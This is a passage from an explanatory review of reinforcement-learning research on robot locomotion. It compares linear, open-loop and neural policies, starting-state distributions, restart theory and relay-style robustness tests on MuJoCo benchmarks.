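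| HalfCheetah | 6,722 | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 11,389 | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 5,146 | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 11,600 | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

The best returns are maxima over every training setting and three seeds, so they show what a linear policy can do rather than what a typical run achieves. Still, the best linear policy on HalfCheetah slightly outscores the 2017 RBF policy, which suggests that the training method caused much of the disadvantage linear policies appeared to have on that task in 2017.

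The humanoid's average return of over 11,500 was the highest that Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. The walker's return of 11,389 includes a survival bonus of 1,000, and the rest requires an average speed of about 10.4 metres per second, roughly that of the men's 100-metre world record. A simulated two-legged body that runs this fast may well be exploiting a quirk of the simulated contacts. Mania and colleagues warned that an algorithm could look better than its rivals by exploiting a simulator's particularities.

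ARS also needed little computation. On one machine with 48 processors, the humanoid reached a return of 6,000 in a median time of 21 minutes. A quarter of the runs took 13 minutes or less, and another quarter took more than 45. TRPO took about a day. Evolution strategies took 10 minutes but used 1,440 processors, for a total of 240 hours of processor time compared with about 16 for ARS.

Random search takes so little computation that Mania and colleagues could repeat training with 100 random seeds on each task, when most papers used fewer than ten. About 70% of the seeds produced successful policies, except on Walker2d, where only 20% did. Some failed runs only needed more time, while others were stuck with a poor way of moving. Among the slower seeds on Humanoid, some learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirling motion, even though the body, reward and form of policy were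 the same. Each gait has its own basin of attraction, so a push test on one trained policy may not describe a policy trained from another seed.

The episode counts in the table also leave out the episodes used to choose the settings. For Hopper, Mania and colleagues tried 36 combinations of step size, noise and number of directions, and the table gives the result for the best one. They considered this a flaw in how the field measures efficiency, since almost any method can look fast on a single task with enough tuning. They argued that a task is one instance of a problem, and that researchers should tune on some instances and test on others.

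### A problem with a known best policy

Nobody knows the highest possible return on the MuJoCo tasks, so a high score may still be far from the best. Mania and colleagues therefore also tested ARS on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state follows x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where u is the command and w is random noise, and the policy must keep a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands small. The earlier one-dimensional example, x′ = 1.2x + bu, has the same form without the noise. The best policy is linear, and if A and B are known, a standard equation gives its exact weights.

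The test case has three state variables. Without control, each grows by 1% per step and adds 1% of its value to each of its neighbours, so the fastest-growing combination of the variables gains 2.4% per step and doubles about every 29 steps. The instability is barely visible in short episodes, so a bad policy is hard to recognize.

ARS found nearly optimal policies, but slowly. Estimating A and B from data and then solving the equation needed orders of magnitude fewer samples. A method that learns the value of each action also needed fewer samples than ARS to stabilize the system, although it had to start from a policy that was already fairly stable. State normalization was impractical because bad policies let the state grow exponentially, which ruins the running averages. So although random search is competitive on the locomotion tasks, it is not an efficient way to learn linear policies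 in general.

### Running on sine waves

A linear policy still reacts to the whole observed state. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint a fixed rhythm instead. "Open-loop" means that the commands depend on time and not on measurements. The target angle of joint i at time t is

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

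where aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so that a leg can swing forward and push back at different rates. All joints share the same two speeds. For Hopper this leaves seven numbers to learn: three sizes, two timings and two speeds. (The first joint's timing is zero by convention, and Hopper's centres are fixed at zero.) An optimizer called CMA-ES searches for good values using only the return of whole episodes.

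The robot still has some feedback, because a controller turns the target angles into torques with the formula k_p(qᵢ − actual angle) − k_d(joint velocity), which acts like a spring and a damper at each joint. The controller responds to each joint's angle and velocity, but nothing measures the torso's height, tilt or speed. Raffin and colleagues counted this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually accept target positions.

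Without feedback, recovery depends on the mechanics of the body and these springs. In the system x′ = 1.2x + u, the gap between two runs that receive the same prewritten commands u grows by 20% per step, whatever the commands are. Two runs that start 0.005 apart are more than 5 apart after 38 steps. If the factor were 0.9, the gap would shrink by itself, and fixed commands would be enough. An open-loop gait can only be a limit cycle if the moving body behaves like the system with factor 0.9.

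Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with ARS and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that trains neural networks and reuses old experience. They ran each method for one million steps on version 4 of the tasks, with ten seeds, and also ran the oscillators for three million.

| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3 million steps | ARS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 267 | 240 |
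| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 2,538 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 2,195 | 10,538 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 444 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 1,241 | 4,514 |

The oscillators' scores of 1,241 on Hopper and 1,235 on Ant are not far above what a motionless robot would get from the survival bonus, so Raffin and colleagues' description of the oscillators' performance as respectable is generous for those two tasks. The results with three million steps are more convincing. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no survival bonus, so even the lower scores there show movement. Two sine waves at 0.62 cycles per second, slightly out of phase, solve Swimmer.

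The oscillators also beat PPO on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. PPO's scores and standard errors are identical on Hopper and Walker2d, probably because of a copying error. When Raffin and colleagues used a single speed for both halves of the swing, Hopper's score fell from 1,241 to 986, while HalfCheetah, Ant and Swimmer scored just as well.

*A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces algorithms that learn a fixed sequence of actions instead of a rhythm, and tests them on a pendulum and two high-dimensional MuJoCo tasks. In the extreme case Andersson and Doherty described, training requires only such a sequence.

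### Sensor noise, pushes and a real quadruped

Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the trained policies. In the sensor tests, they added noise to the first number in the observation (for Hopper, the height of the torso), set it to zero, or fixed it at 5. SAC's performance dropped rapidly. ARS and PPO held up best among the learned policies but still got worse. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't use that number.

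SAC didn't need this input either. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on the input, the policy learned to ignore it and performed much better under the faults. The ordinary SAC policy had come to depend on the input, and this dependence didn't lower its training return because the sensor never failed in training.

In the push test, a force of 5 newtons pushed the body in a random direction about 50 times per episode, which did hurt the oscillators' performance. Raffin and colleagues acknowledged that open-loop control is vulnerable to disturbances and can't recover from falls, and recommended combining a rhythm with feedback.

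Their last test moved the policies to a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and legs. The simulator modelled the springs but not the motors, so the real robot's dynamics differed from those in simulation. Training did not randomize the physics. SAC's speed fell 95%, from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the real robot. The oscillators' speed fell 35%, from 0.55 to 0.36, which set a speed record for that robot.

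This result is probably due more to smoothness than to simplicity. SAC sent rapidly changing commands that the real motors couldn't follow well, while sine waves are smooth by design. SAC also observed only the joints' positions and velocities in this test, so it had no torso measurements to help it balance. The test shows that an unconstrained network can exploit motors that exist only in simulation, but not how a network would have done with smooth commands.

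### Linear policies that place a biped's feet

A policy can also combine feedback with built-in structure. Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains*, used ARS to train a linear policy that shapes the path of a four-legged robot's feet, and reported that the policy handled slopes and pushes in simulation. Krishna, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Policies are Sufficient to Realize Robust Bipedal Walking on Challenging Terrains*, applied the approach to Digit, a 48-kilogram two-legged robot built by Agility Robotics.

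The policy for Digit reads twelve numbers, such as the torso's tilt, the errors in its velocity and the slope of the ground. Instead of torques, it outputs five numbers that describe a step: its length, its direction, and three shifts of the foot's path. Each foot follows half an ellipse. Other controllers convert that path into joint angles, keep the swinging foot parallel to the ground, and hold the torso upright with hand-tuned gains. A full matrix would have 60 entries, but Krishna and colleagues used what they knew about walking to choose 13 to be learned, and fixed the rest at zero. For example, the policy for stairs can raise the foot when the robot suddenly slows down, as it does when a toe hits a step.

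ARS trained the slope policy in MuJoCo on slopes between −13° and 13°. In simulation, the policy then climbed slopes of up to 25° and descended slopes of up to 20°. With the same weights, the real robot climbed slopes of up to 11° and steps of up to 8 cm. After a sideways push while it walked in place, its joints returned to their usual cycle, but the evidence is a plot and a video, which don't show how often this would happen.

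An earlier version of the matrix, without the enforced zeros, contained links that made no physical sense, such as a sideways shift of the foot in response to forward tilt. These links did no noticeable harm in simulation, but on the real robot their effect grew and the policy failed. Krishna and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting to the simulator. Both versions were linear, so linearity can't explain why the version with enforced zeros worked.

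Krishna and colleagues also compared their linear policy with a small neural network from *Robust Feedback Motion Policy Design Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The linear policy did better on slopes from −25° to 25°, and the network failed to adapt to descents. But the network controlled joints rather than foot positions and had been trained without difficult terrain in the 2021 paper, so the two policies differed in at least three ways.

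### What simple policies prove about the benchmarks

There is a strong case that these benchmarks are easy, in the sense that a small policy can move the body forward. A linear policy is enough for all six tasks, and a few sine waves get moderate results on several. Success on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a method can learn complicated behaviour.

Finding a good policy can still be hard, and getting the highest scores can be harder. ARS failed on 80% of seeds for Walker2d, and Humanoid took 142,600 episodes, up to 25 days of simulated running. In 2018, Mania and colleagues reported that ARS beat SAC's published results on Hopper and Walker2d but trailed them on HalfCheetah (5,024 against about 11,500 after ten million steps) and Ant. In Raffin and colleagues' 2023 comparison, SAC beat ARS on every task except Swimmer when both ran for a million steps, with almost five times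 its return on HalfCheetah and seven times on Walker2d. The claim that random search matches the best methods in sample efficiency no longer holds against a well-implemented SAC.

The tasks are still useful for research. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a physical variant of the Ant task, built for research on learning algorithms. But SAC's higher returns were measured from the same narrow range of starting states as the linear policies' lower returns, so they give little information about recovery after a push.

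### Whether simple policies are more robust

The evidence for this second inference is much weaker. A policy that doesn't read a sensor is safe from faults in that sensor, but it also can't use the sensor to recover. The oscillators, for example, were unaffected by sensor noise but couldn't respond to a tilted torso. The 13-parameter policy for Digit worked because its designers kept the useful links and removed the harmful ones, which required knowledge of walking.

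What a policy controls may matter more than whether it is a matrix or a network. *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025) also has a learned policy for Digit choose where the foot lands, and credits this design with better robustness to trips and rough ground. A bad output then misplaces a step, but the lower controllers still keep the leg's motion smooth.

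Complicated policies can be robust too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), a neural network controlled Cassie, a real two-legged robot, while a person dragged its body back and forth at random. The robot moved with the force and kept walking. The tests included pushes of under a second and forces that lasted more than three seconds, which is longer than the history of inputs and outputs given to the policy.

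The 2017 experiment came closest to changing only the form of the policy, and its linear policies were no more robust than its RBF policies.

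## Widening the range of starting poses by degrees

The 2017 walkers that trained from wide starts began half of their episodes on the ground, a big jump from a start within 0.3° of a single pose. Reda and colleagues tested ranges in between. They worked in PyBullet, where each joint angle normally starts within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of zero, and replaced that range with one that grows with a factor κ:

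starting angle = a uniform draw between κθ_min and κθ_max,

where θ_min and θ_max are the joint's lower and upper limits. At κ = 1, a joint can start anywhere it can turn. At κ = 0.3, a joint that turns from −150° to 0°, like the thigh hinge in MuJoCo's Hopper, starts between −45° and 0°. The formula changes only joint angles, so the torso still begins upright.

κ scales each joint's range separately, so a moderate κ covers only a small fraction of the possible poses. Walker2d has six joints, so κ = 0.3 covers 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, of them, and κ = 0.7 covers 12%.

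### Scores at each width

Reda and colleagues trained neural network policies with TD3, using the same ten random seeds for every setting. On each widened range, they tested both the policies trained on that range and those trained only on PyBullet's default starts. The table gives average returns.

| Body | κ | Default training, default test | Default training, wide test | Wide training, wide test |
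|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.3 | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 2,459 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker2d | 0.7 | 2,459 | 61 | 1,256 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 2,300 | 1,287 | 1,623 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 2,300 | 761 | 1,358 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 2,300 | 397 | 995 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 2,300 | 326 | 529 |
| Hopper | 1 | 2,300 | 326 | 529 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
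| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

The clearest result is for Walker2d at κ = 0.3. The walker trained on default starts loses 74% of its return when only the starting angles change. Training on the wider range brings the return back to 4% below the default score. In PyBullet, the episode ends when the walker falls, so this result, unlike the 2017 experiment, suggests that wider starts can help even with termination, at least when the robot begins upright.

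At κ = 1, the default-trained walker scores 10. It earns a survival bonus of 1 per step, so it probably fell almost at once.

Hopper also benefits from wide training, but the gains are smaller. Its rows for κ = 0.5 and κ = 1 are identical in both columns, even to the two decimal places given in the original. Two different experiments are unlikely to produce the same two averages, so one row is probably a copying error. The trend from κ = 0.2 to κ = 0.4 doesn't depend on either row.

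For HalfCheetah, widening the range of starting poses didn't help. When both policies were tested on the wide range, the one trained on default starts did 6% better than the one trained on the wide range. The table doesn't include the spread between seeds, so that difference may be due to chance.

### Bodies that settle after a fall

Reda and colleagues found that the starting range affected learning less for Ant and HalfCheetah than for the other two bodies. They believe this is because these bodies are naturally stable once they have fallen to the ground. Many different starts then soon lead to similar states, so the policy has fewer situations to learn. A one-legged hopper that starts with its joints at odd angles is more likely to topple and can topple in many ways.

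This explains why Ant's score after wide training was only 8% below its default score. It explains less well why the default-trained policy lost half of its return on wide starts. If all starts led to states that this policy had already seen in training, its return should have dropped less.

Perhaps the wide starts lead Ant to a few resting states that are easy to learn from but rare in default training. HalfCheetah may have already reached its resting states in default training, because its episodes don't end when it falls. Reda and colleagues didn't compare the states the policies visited, so this is only a guess.

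### What wider starts cost

Training from a wider range of starting poses ended with a lower return on all four bodies. Walker2d's return was 4% lower at κ = 0.3, 27% lower at κ = 0.5 and 76% lower at κ = 1. Hopper's was already 29% lower at κ = 0.2. Most bodies also learned more slowly. Reda and colleagues explain that a narrow range of starts lets the algorithm concentrate on a few states until the policy can act well in them, while very different starts produce experience from unconnected regions of the state space.

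However, wide starts are harder, so a lower score on them doesn't show how much worse the policy learned. In the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, with u limited to 1, no policy recovers from a distance above 5. If a test draws x uniformly between −10 and 10, even a perfect policy fails in half of the episodes. The κ = 1 walker's score of 585 could mean that most of its starts were impossible to recover from, that training went badly, or some of both.

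In HalfCheetah, changing the starting poses alone lowered the default-trained policy's score from 2,808 to 2,118. The starts can therefore account for most of the gap between 2,808 and the wide-trained policy's 2,002.

Reda and colleagues don't report testing the wide-trained policies on default starts, which would help separate the two effects. If the κ = 1 walker scored about 2,459 on default starts, its low score on wide starts would come from the starts themselves, whereas a score of about 585 would mean that wide training had failed to teach it to walk well.

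They conclude that training on a wider range of starting poses makes policies more robust. They tested each of these policies only on the range it was trained on, so the evidence supports this conclusion only for starts inside that range. The tests don't show whether a walker trained at κ = 0.3 can cope with κ = 0.5 or with a push.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a similar problem with its own tests. It trained separate recovery policies for Ant, HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot Go1 from aggressively randomized starts. The recovery policy takes over when a second policy, which is still learning the task, gets the robot into trouble. A test on randomized starts measures recovery only from states the designer picked, but the learning policy can also leave the robot face down, which those starts excluded.

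Widening the range can sometimes make learning easier. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues had the policy output target joint angles instead of torques. The policy tended to settle on one constant set of targets, which kept the walker standing still and earned the survival bonus. They trained it at κ = 0.3 for 180,000 steps, until it had a basic gait, and then switched to the default start. A fixed pose probably keeps the walker upright from one familiar start but not from many different ones, so the wider range favored policies that moved.

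### The width of the range and the number of starts

A wide range of starts helps little if training draws only a few starts from it. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of starts used in training. They trained policies on a fixed set of random seeds, each of which always produced the same start, and tested them on 100 seeds. A policy that scores well on the training seeds but poorly on new ones has overfitted to the starts it trained on.

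They used PPO on two MuJoCo tasks with robot arms. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves its tip to a target point, and in Thrower, an arm throws a ball into a box. The seed also sets the position of the target or box. Reacher policies generalized well even when trained on few seeds. Thrower policies showed a clear generalization gap with one or two training seeds, but with five or more they could handle new box positions. When there were five boxes and only one was correct, the policies overfitted even with 100 training seeds.

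Zhang and colleagues also multiplied Thrower's starting state by up to 100 at test time, which tests width and number together.

| Training seeds | Normal starts | Starts × 20 | Starts × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −101 | −110 |
| 2 | −75 | −78 | −85 |
| 5 | −53 | −54 | −65 |
| 10 | −54 | −57 | −71 |
| 100 | −50 | −50 | −59 |

Training on five seeds instead of one raised the return by about 48 points. Widening the test starts by a factor of 20 lowered it by less than 4 points, and widening them by a factor of 100 lowered it by between 9 and 17. So the number of starts mattered more than their width on this task. This may not hold for running robots, because they can fall over, unlike an arm fixed in place, and because the effect of widening by a given factor depends on how narrow the original range was.

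The experiment still helps interpret the κ results. Standard locomotion training draws a new start for every episode, so the default-trained walker practised from thousands of starts, but all of them lay within 5.7° of the same pose. More draws from that range would have done little to prepare it for κ = 0.3.

### The restart distribution

The theoretical case for training from other starting states is older than these benchmarks. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) considered a learner that can restart in states drawn from a restart distribution μ chosen by the designer. A designer can use one in any simulator that can place a robot in a chosen state, but not when the learner must follow a single unbroken run.

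Their argument starts from the fact that improving a policy in a state it rarely visits barely changes the return from the true starts, even if the best policy needs to visit that state. In one example, the goal is at the right end of a corridor, and two of the three available actions lead left. If the corridor's length is 50, a learner that starts at the left end and picks actions at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, it has no information about which way to go. With restarts spread evenly along the corridor, some episodes begin next to the goal.

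A second example has only two states, and the policy initially spends 20% of its time in one of them, j. As the policy improves in the other state, it stays there more and visits j less, until it spends as little as one ten-millionth of its time in j. The return then hardly rises for a very long time, because the policy has almost no experience in j to learn from. Similarly, a robot that gets better at staying upright collects less and less experience of stumbling.

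Kakade and Langford then bounded how far a trained policy π can be from the best policy π*. The bound uses the advantage of an action, its gain over the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and the argument has three steps:

1. The difference in return between π* and π equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of π*'s actions, averaged over the states that π* visits.
2. Training can make the remaining advantages small only on average over the states that π visits from the restart distribution. Call that average ε.
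3. If no state has a share of π*'s time more than C times its share of π's time, the average in step 1 is at most Cε.

So

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Cε/(1 − γ), with C = the largest value of d_π*(s)/d_π(s).

J is scaled to an average reward per step, and both visited-state distributions discount later steps by the factor γ. The result holds for any test distribution, so d_π* can describe how often the best policy visits each state when it starts from the wide range of poses, while d_π describes the same for the trained policy during training.

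Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) named a ratio of this kind the distribution mismatch coefficient in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. They define it with the restart distribution μ in the denominator instead of d_π. An episode's first state has weight 1 − γ in d_π, so d_π(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), and replacing d_π with μ in the bound adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose a walker has only two states, "steady" and "stumbling", and the highest reward per step is 1. The best policy spends 80% of its time steady and 20% stumbling when it begins from wide starts. The learner spent 99.9% of its time steady and 0.1% stumbling in narrow training. The ratios are 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8, for steady and 0.2/0.001 = 200 for stumbling. C is the larger ratio, 200.

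Suppose training has reduced the average remaining advantage to 0.00001. If all of it comes from stumbling, which makes up 0.1% of the time in training, the remaining advantage while stumbling could be as large as 0.01. From wide starts, stumbling makes up 20% of the best policy's time, so the average advantage could rise to 0.002. With γ = 0.99, the loss in return can be 0.002/0.01 = 0.2, or a fifth of the highest possible reward.

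If training had instead split the learner's time evenly, the ratios would be 1.6 and 0.4, so C would be 1.6. With the same ε, the loss could be at most 0.0016. This worst possible loss is 125 times smaller, even though the walker's body and the best policy are the same.

### Why a uniform range can be a poor choice

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that the coefficient is finite only if the training starts cover every state that the best policy visits. A uniform μ guarantees this, and the coefficient is then at most the number of states, which can be enormous. Dividing each of Walker2d's six joint angles into ten bins gives a million combinations, so a uniform start gives each a share of one in a million. If a good gait spends 5% of its time in one of them, the ratio of the two shares is 50,000.

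That may be part of the reason why very wide starts make training less efficient. They cover unfamiliar poses but leave fewer episodes for the states of an ordinary gait. The bound is a worst case, though, and the actual loss of efficiency may be much smaller, because a robot that recovers from an odd pose goes on to practise its gait in the same episode.

Kakade and Langford suggested either choosing starts from prior knowledge of which states a good policy tends to visit, or mixing the wide distribution μ with the true one, ρ₀. The mixture, (1 − β)μ + βρ₀, keeps a fixed share β of true starts. It also matters when the policy is restricted to a limited form, such as a linear one, because the best linear policy for wide starts may be a poor one for ordinary running. An unrestricted best policy avoids this problem because it is best from every start.

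The theory doesn't apply equally to all algorithms. For some plain gradient methods, Agarwal and colleagues proved bounds on the number of updates that grow with the square of the coefficient. They also built a chain of states where the gradient is almost zero even though the policy is far from optimal, so methods that only follow the gradient can't avoid the problem.

They proved a bound without the coefficient for the natural policy gradient, the method used in the 2017 experiment. In their setting, the inverse of the Fisher matrix cancels the effect of how often the policy visits each state. But the proof assumes separate parameters for each state and exact knowledge of every advantage, even in states that training never reaches. When the policy can only approximate the best actions, their bounds include the coefficient again, so the brittle policies of 2017 don't contradict the theory.

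### Choosing starts in recent work

Some recent work trains robots on something close to κ = 1. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) trained a legged robot with an arm and drew every starting joint angle uniformly from its full range. The body's starting height varied from 0.2 to 1.3 m and its tilt by up to 0.5 radians (29°) in each direction, and an episode ended if the body touched the ground. Training from the full range of joint angles is therefore practical for at least some legged robots, whatever its effect on PyBullet's walker.

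A designer can also widen the range of starting poses during training. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) began most standing starts in a deep squat, then widened the range to all reasonable standing poses as performance improved. Other episodes started in mid-air, just before touchdown or after landing. For the airborne starts, it took positions and velocities from the path of a suitable jump, so the robot began in states that a successful jump would pass through. This is close to Kakade and Langford's first suggestion.

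Sampling joint angles uniformly can also produce poses that no real fall would. *KungfuAthleteBot* generated fallen poses by switching off the simulated motors and letting the robot drop under gravity, with random friction at the contacts. Each episode then began either from one of these poses or from the movement the robot had to copy, with a fixed probability for each. Restarting from states a policy reached earlier also avoids impossible poses.

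*ReLoco* (2026) also mixes starting states when training a humanoid. Half of the simulated robots start at a random point in a get-up movement, anywhere from fallen to nearly upright, and the rest start from a full library of walking and recovery movements. Every 15 to 20 seconds, the training changes the robot's velocity by up to 5 metres per second forwards or backwards. These pushes can knock the robot over, and they add states that arise in the middle of a run.

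Two other methods use the policy's own results to decide how often to use each start. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, drew starts from a small number of expert demonstrations and favoured those from which episodes ended early. If an episode lasts L steps out of a possible H, its start gets a weight of (H − L)/H, with a small minimum so that no start disappears. This rule would favour hopeless starts if it were used on arbitrary poses, since those always end early. Successful demonstrations contain no such starts, because the expert got through all of them. They reported faster learning and better results from unfamiliar starts, but they tested the method in a maze with lava pits rather than on a running robot.

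*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) tested the idea on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, with 13 types of terrain. Before training, the paper drew 104,000 combinations of terrain, starting pose and goal. During training, it sampled them in proportion to roughly p^1.65 × (1 − p)^0.85, where p is the policy's success rate over the last 100 attempts at that combination. A combination with a 66% success rate comes up about ten times as often as one with a 99% rate, and about thirty times as often as one with a 5% rate. Starts from which the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails therefore take up little of the training, although neither kind disappears.

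With about a million simulated robots running in parallel, this method reached an average success rate of 73%. A rival method, which favors sampling situations where the estimate of future reward is most wrong, reached 54%. Much of the performance lost when training from a wide range of starting poses may therefore come from sampling them badly. Terrain and goals varied along with the starting poses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poses. The test situations also came from the same distribution as the training ones.

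## Taking over from another policy in mid-run

When a walker scores badly from random joint angles, it is unclear how many of those poses any policy could have recovered from. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, avoided this problem by taking starting states from the successful runs of a different policy. That policy had the same body and physics and kept running for hundreds of steps after each of these states, so if the tested policy falls from one of them, the fault is in the policy rather than the state.

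### The relay test

The test is called relay evaluation because one policy runs the first stretch and another takes over. A state counts as controllable if it lies on a run with a high return and that run continues for at least L more steps. With L set to 500 and runs limited to 1,000 steps, every takeover happens in the first half of a run.

Lan and colleagues trained ten policies with each of four algorithms on each of four tasks (Humanoid, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant), 160 policies in all. Each policy served both as a source of states and as a test policy. They ran each source policy 200 times, kept the 100 runs with the highest returns, and sampled five states from each, for 500 states per source. A test policy started from each of these states and passed if it lasted 500 steps without the simulator ending the episode. When source and test policies come from the same algorithm, each failure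 rate is therefore based on up to 45,000 takeovers (10 test policies × 9 sources × 500 states).

The method finds only some of the recoverable states. It misses a hopper lying on the ground, for example, because no successful run of a standard policy passes through that pose. Some of the sampled states come from early in a run, when the robot is still near the starting pose that every policy trained from, so failure rates in full stride may be higher than the averages.

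Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed an earlier version of the relay test in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, although Lan and colleagues believed that nobody had discussed such a test before. The earlier version, called "agent swaps", starts a policy midway through another policy's run. Witty, Lee and colleagues used a version of Amidar, a video game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. In one example, filling in a single line before the start cut the policy's reward to about a tenth, even though it left less work to do. The relay test also requires the source run to succeed.

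### Failure rates of SAC, TD3 and PPO

Each cell in the table gives two failure rates in percent. The number before the arrow is the reference rate, for policies that restart from their own sampled states. The number after it is the rate for policies that take over from others trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed.

| Task | SAC | TD3 | PPO | PPO trained on altered observations |
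|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 → 38.0 | 0.6 → 60.5 | 3.9 → 81.6 | 0.1 → 77.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.8 → 26.9 | 0.3 → 36.9 | 0.0 → 70.1 | 0.6 → 76.2 |
| Hopper | 0.4 → 32.6 | 0.5 → 19.8 | 0.9 → 56.5 | 0.0 → 39.5 |
| Ant | 0.6 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 | 1.3 → 3.8 |

On Humanoid, PPO policies fail on 81.6% of the states taken from other PPO policies, while the policies that produced those states fail on 3.9%. The gap is large on every body except Ant, where the failure rate is at most 10% for every pairing of algorithms. The highest failure rate in the study is 96.2%, for TD3 policies on Humanoid that take over from the PPO policies trained on altered observations.

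The reference rates are a little odd, because in a deterministic simulator a policy without action noise should repeat its earlier run exactly and never fail. Something must have differed the second time, perhaps noise in the actions or an incomplete copy of the simulator's internal state. The difference accounts for a few percentage points at most.

SAC has the lowest failure rate in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and source algorithm. Lan and colleagues suggest that this is because SAC adds a bonus for random actions to the reward, which makes the robot explore more states during training. The comparison with TD3 supports this explanation fairly well, since both algorithms used the same network size and software and trained for three million steps. On states from SAC humanoids, SAC fails 38.0% of the time and TD3 fails 83.9%. The comparison with PPO is weaker evidence, because PPO trained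 for only one million steps, which may partly explain its poor results.

Individual results also vary a lot. SAC's 32.6% on Hopper has a standard deviation of 36.0, so some takeovers must have gone almost perfectly while others failed most of the time. A test with only one or two sources could therefore produce almost any result.

Average return from the standard start does not predict these failures. The humanoids trained on altered observations had the highest average return (6,614, against 5,646 for SAC), yet they failed on 77% of each other's states.

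### Why training on altered observations didn't help much

The policies in the table's last column come from SA-PPO for Humanoid and ATLA-PPO for the other bodies. Both methods train a policy to keep working when an adversary slightly changes its observations.

When the policy started from states that ordinary PPO policies had reached, this training lowered the failure rate from 81.6% to 63.2% on Humanoid and from 56.5% to 36.8% on Hopper. It made almost no difference on Ant, and the rate rose from 70.1% to 75.1% on Walker2d.

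A policy that takes over in mid-run may start in a state it has never visited, even though it observes that state correctly, whereas an altered observation gives it a slightly wrong reading of a familiar state. Training with altered observations can make a policy's actions change less abruptly from one state to the next, which probably helps a little with unfamiliar states too. But the robot still spends most of its training in states close to its own gait.

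### What counts as a failure

Lan and colleagues left out HalfCheetah because it has no termination condition, and so no standard criterion for failure. They could have used a very low return instead, as they did in an additional test on Humanoid. HalfCheetah lost only about a quarter of its return when it started from random poses, so leaving it out may have removed one of the easier bodies.

The condition may also understate Ant's failure rate. Lan and colleagues attribute the low rate to Ant's four legs, which make it harder to topple. But the current rules have no tilt limit, although Lan and colleagues list one, so an ant on its back can also pass. Without returns for Ant's takeovers, it is hard to tell how many of the successful ants were still running.

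For the other bodies, policies that pass usually do run. SAC humanoid policies that survived taking over from another SAC policy earned a reward of 2,733 over the next 500 steps, compared with 2,743 for the source policy from the same states.

Conversely, the condition might end episodes that a policy could still have saved. To check this, Lan and colleagues let SAC humanoids continue after the condition was met and counted a failure only if the return over 500 steps stayed below a threshold. A normal return is about 2,800.

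| Source of the states | Termination | Return below 500 | Return below 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| TD3 | 33.6 | 21.6 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 48.8 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| SA-PPO | 83.8 | 81.8 | 83.0 |

Most of the failures remain whichever threshold is used. Lan and colleagues conclude that the termination condition isn't too strict and that most of the terminated runs had no chance of a high score. This is true of these policies, but they had never practised getting up.

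Most failures happen early, during the transition from one gait to the other. When SAC humanoid policies took over from other SAC policies, the humanoid fell within 50 steps (three quarters of a second) in 21.1% of cases and within 100 steps in 30.7%. It fell during the remaining 400 steps in only about 7% of cases.

### Posture, speed and habit

Lan and colleagues watched the SAC humanoids run and noticed that each policy kept its upper body balanced by holding it in a fixed posture, which differed between policies. After a takeover, the new policy has to move the body from the old posture into its own without losing balance, which it never had to do in training.

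They also mapped the states of the two best Humanoid policies from each of SAC, TD3 and PPO. The map uses t-SNE, which arranges points with many coordinates in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The six policies' states formed separate clusters with almost no overlap, even for policies trained with the same algorithm.

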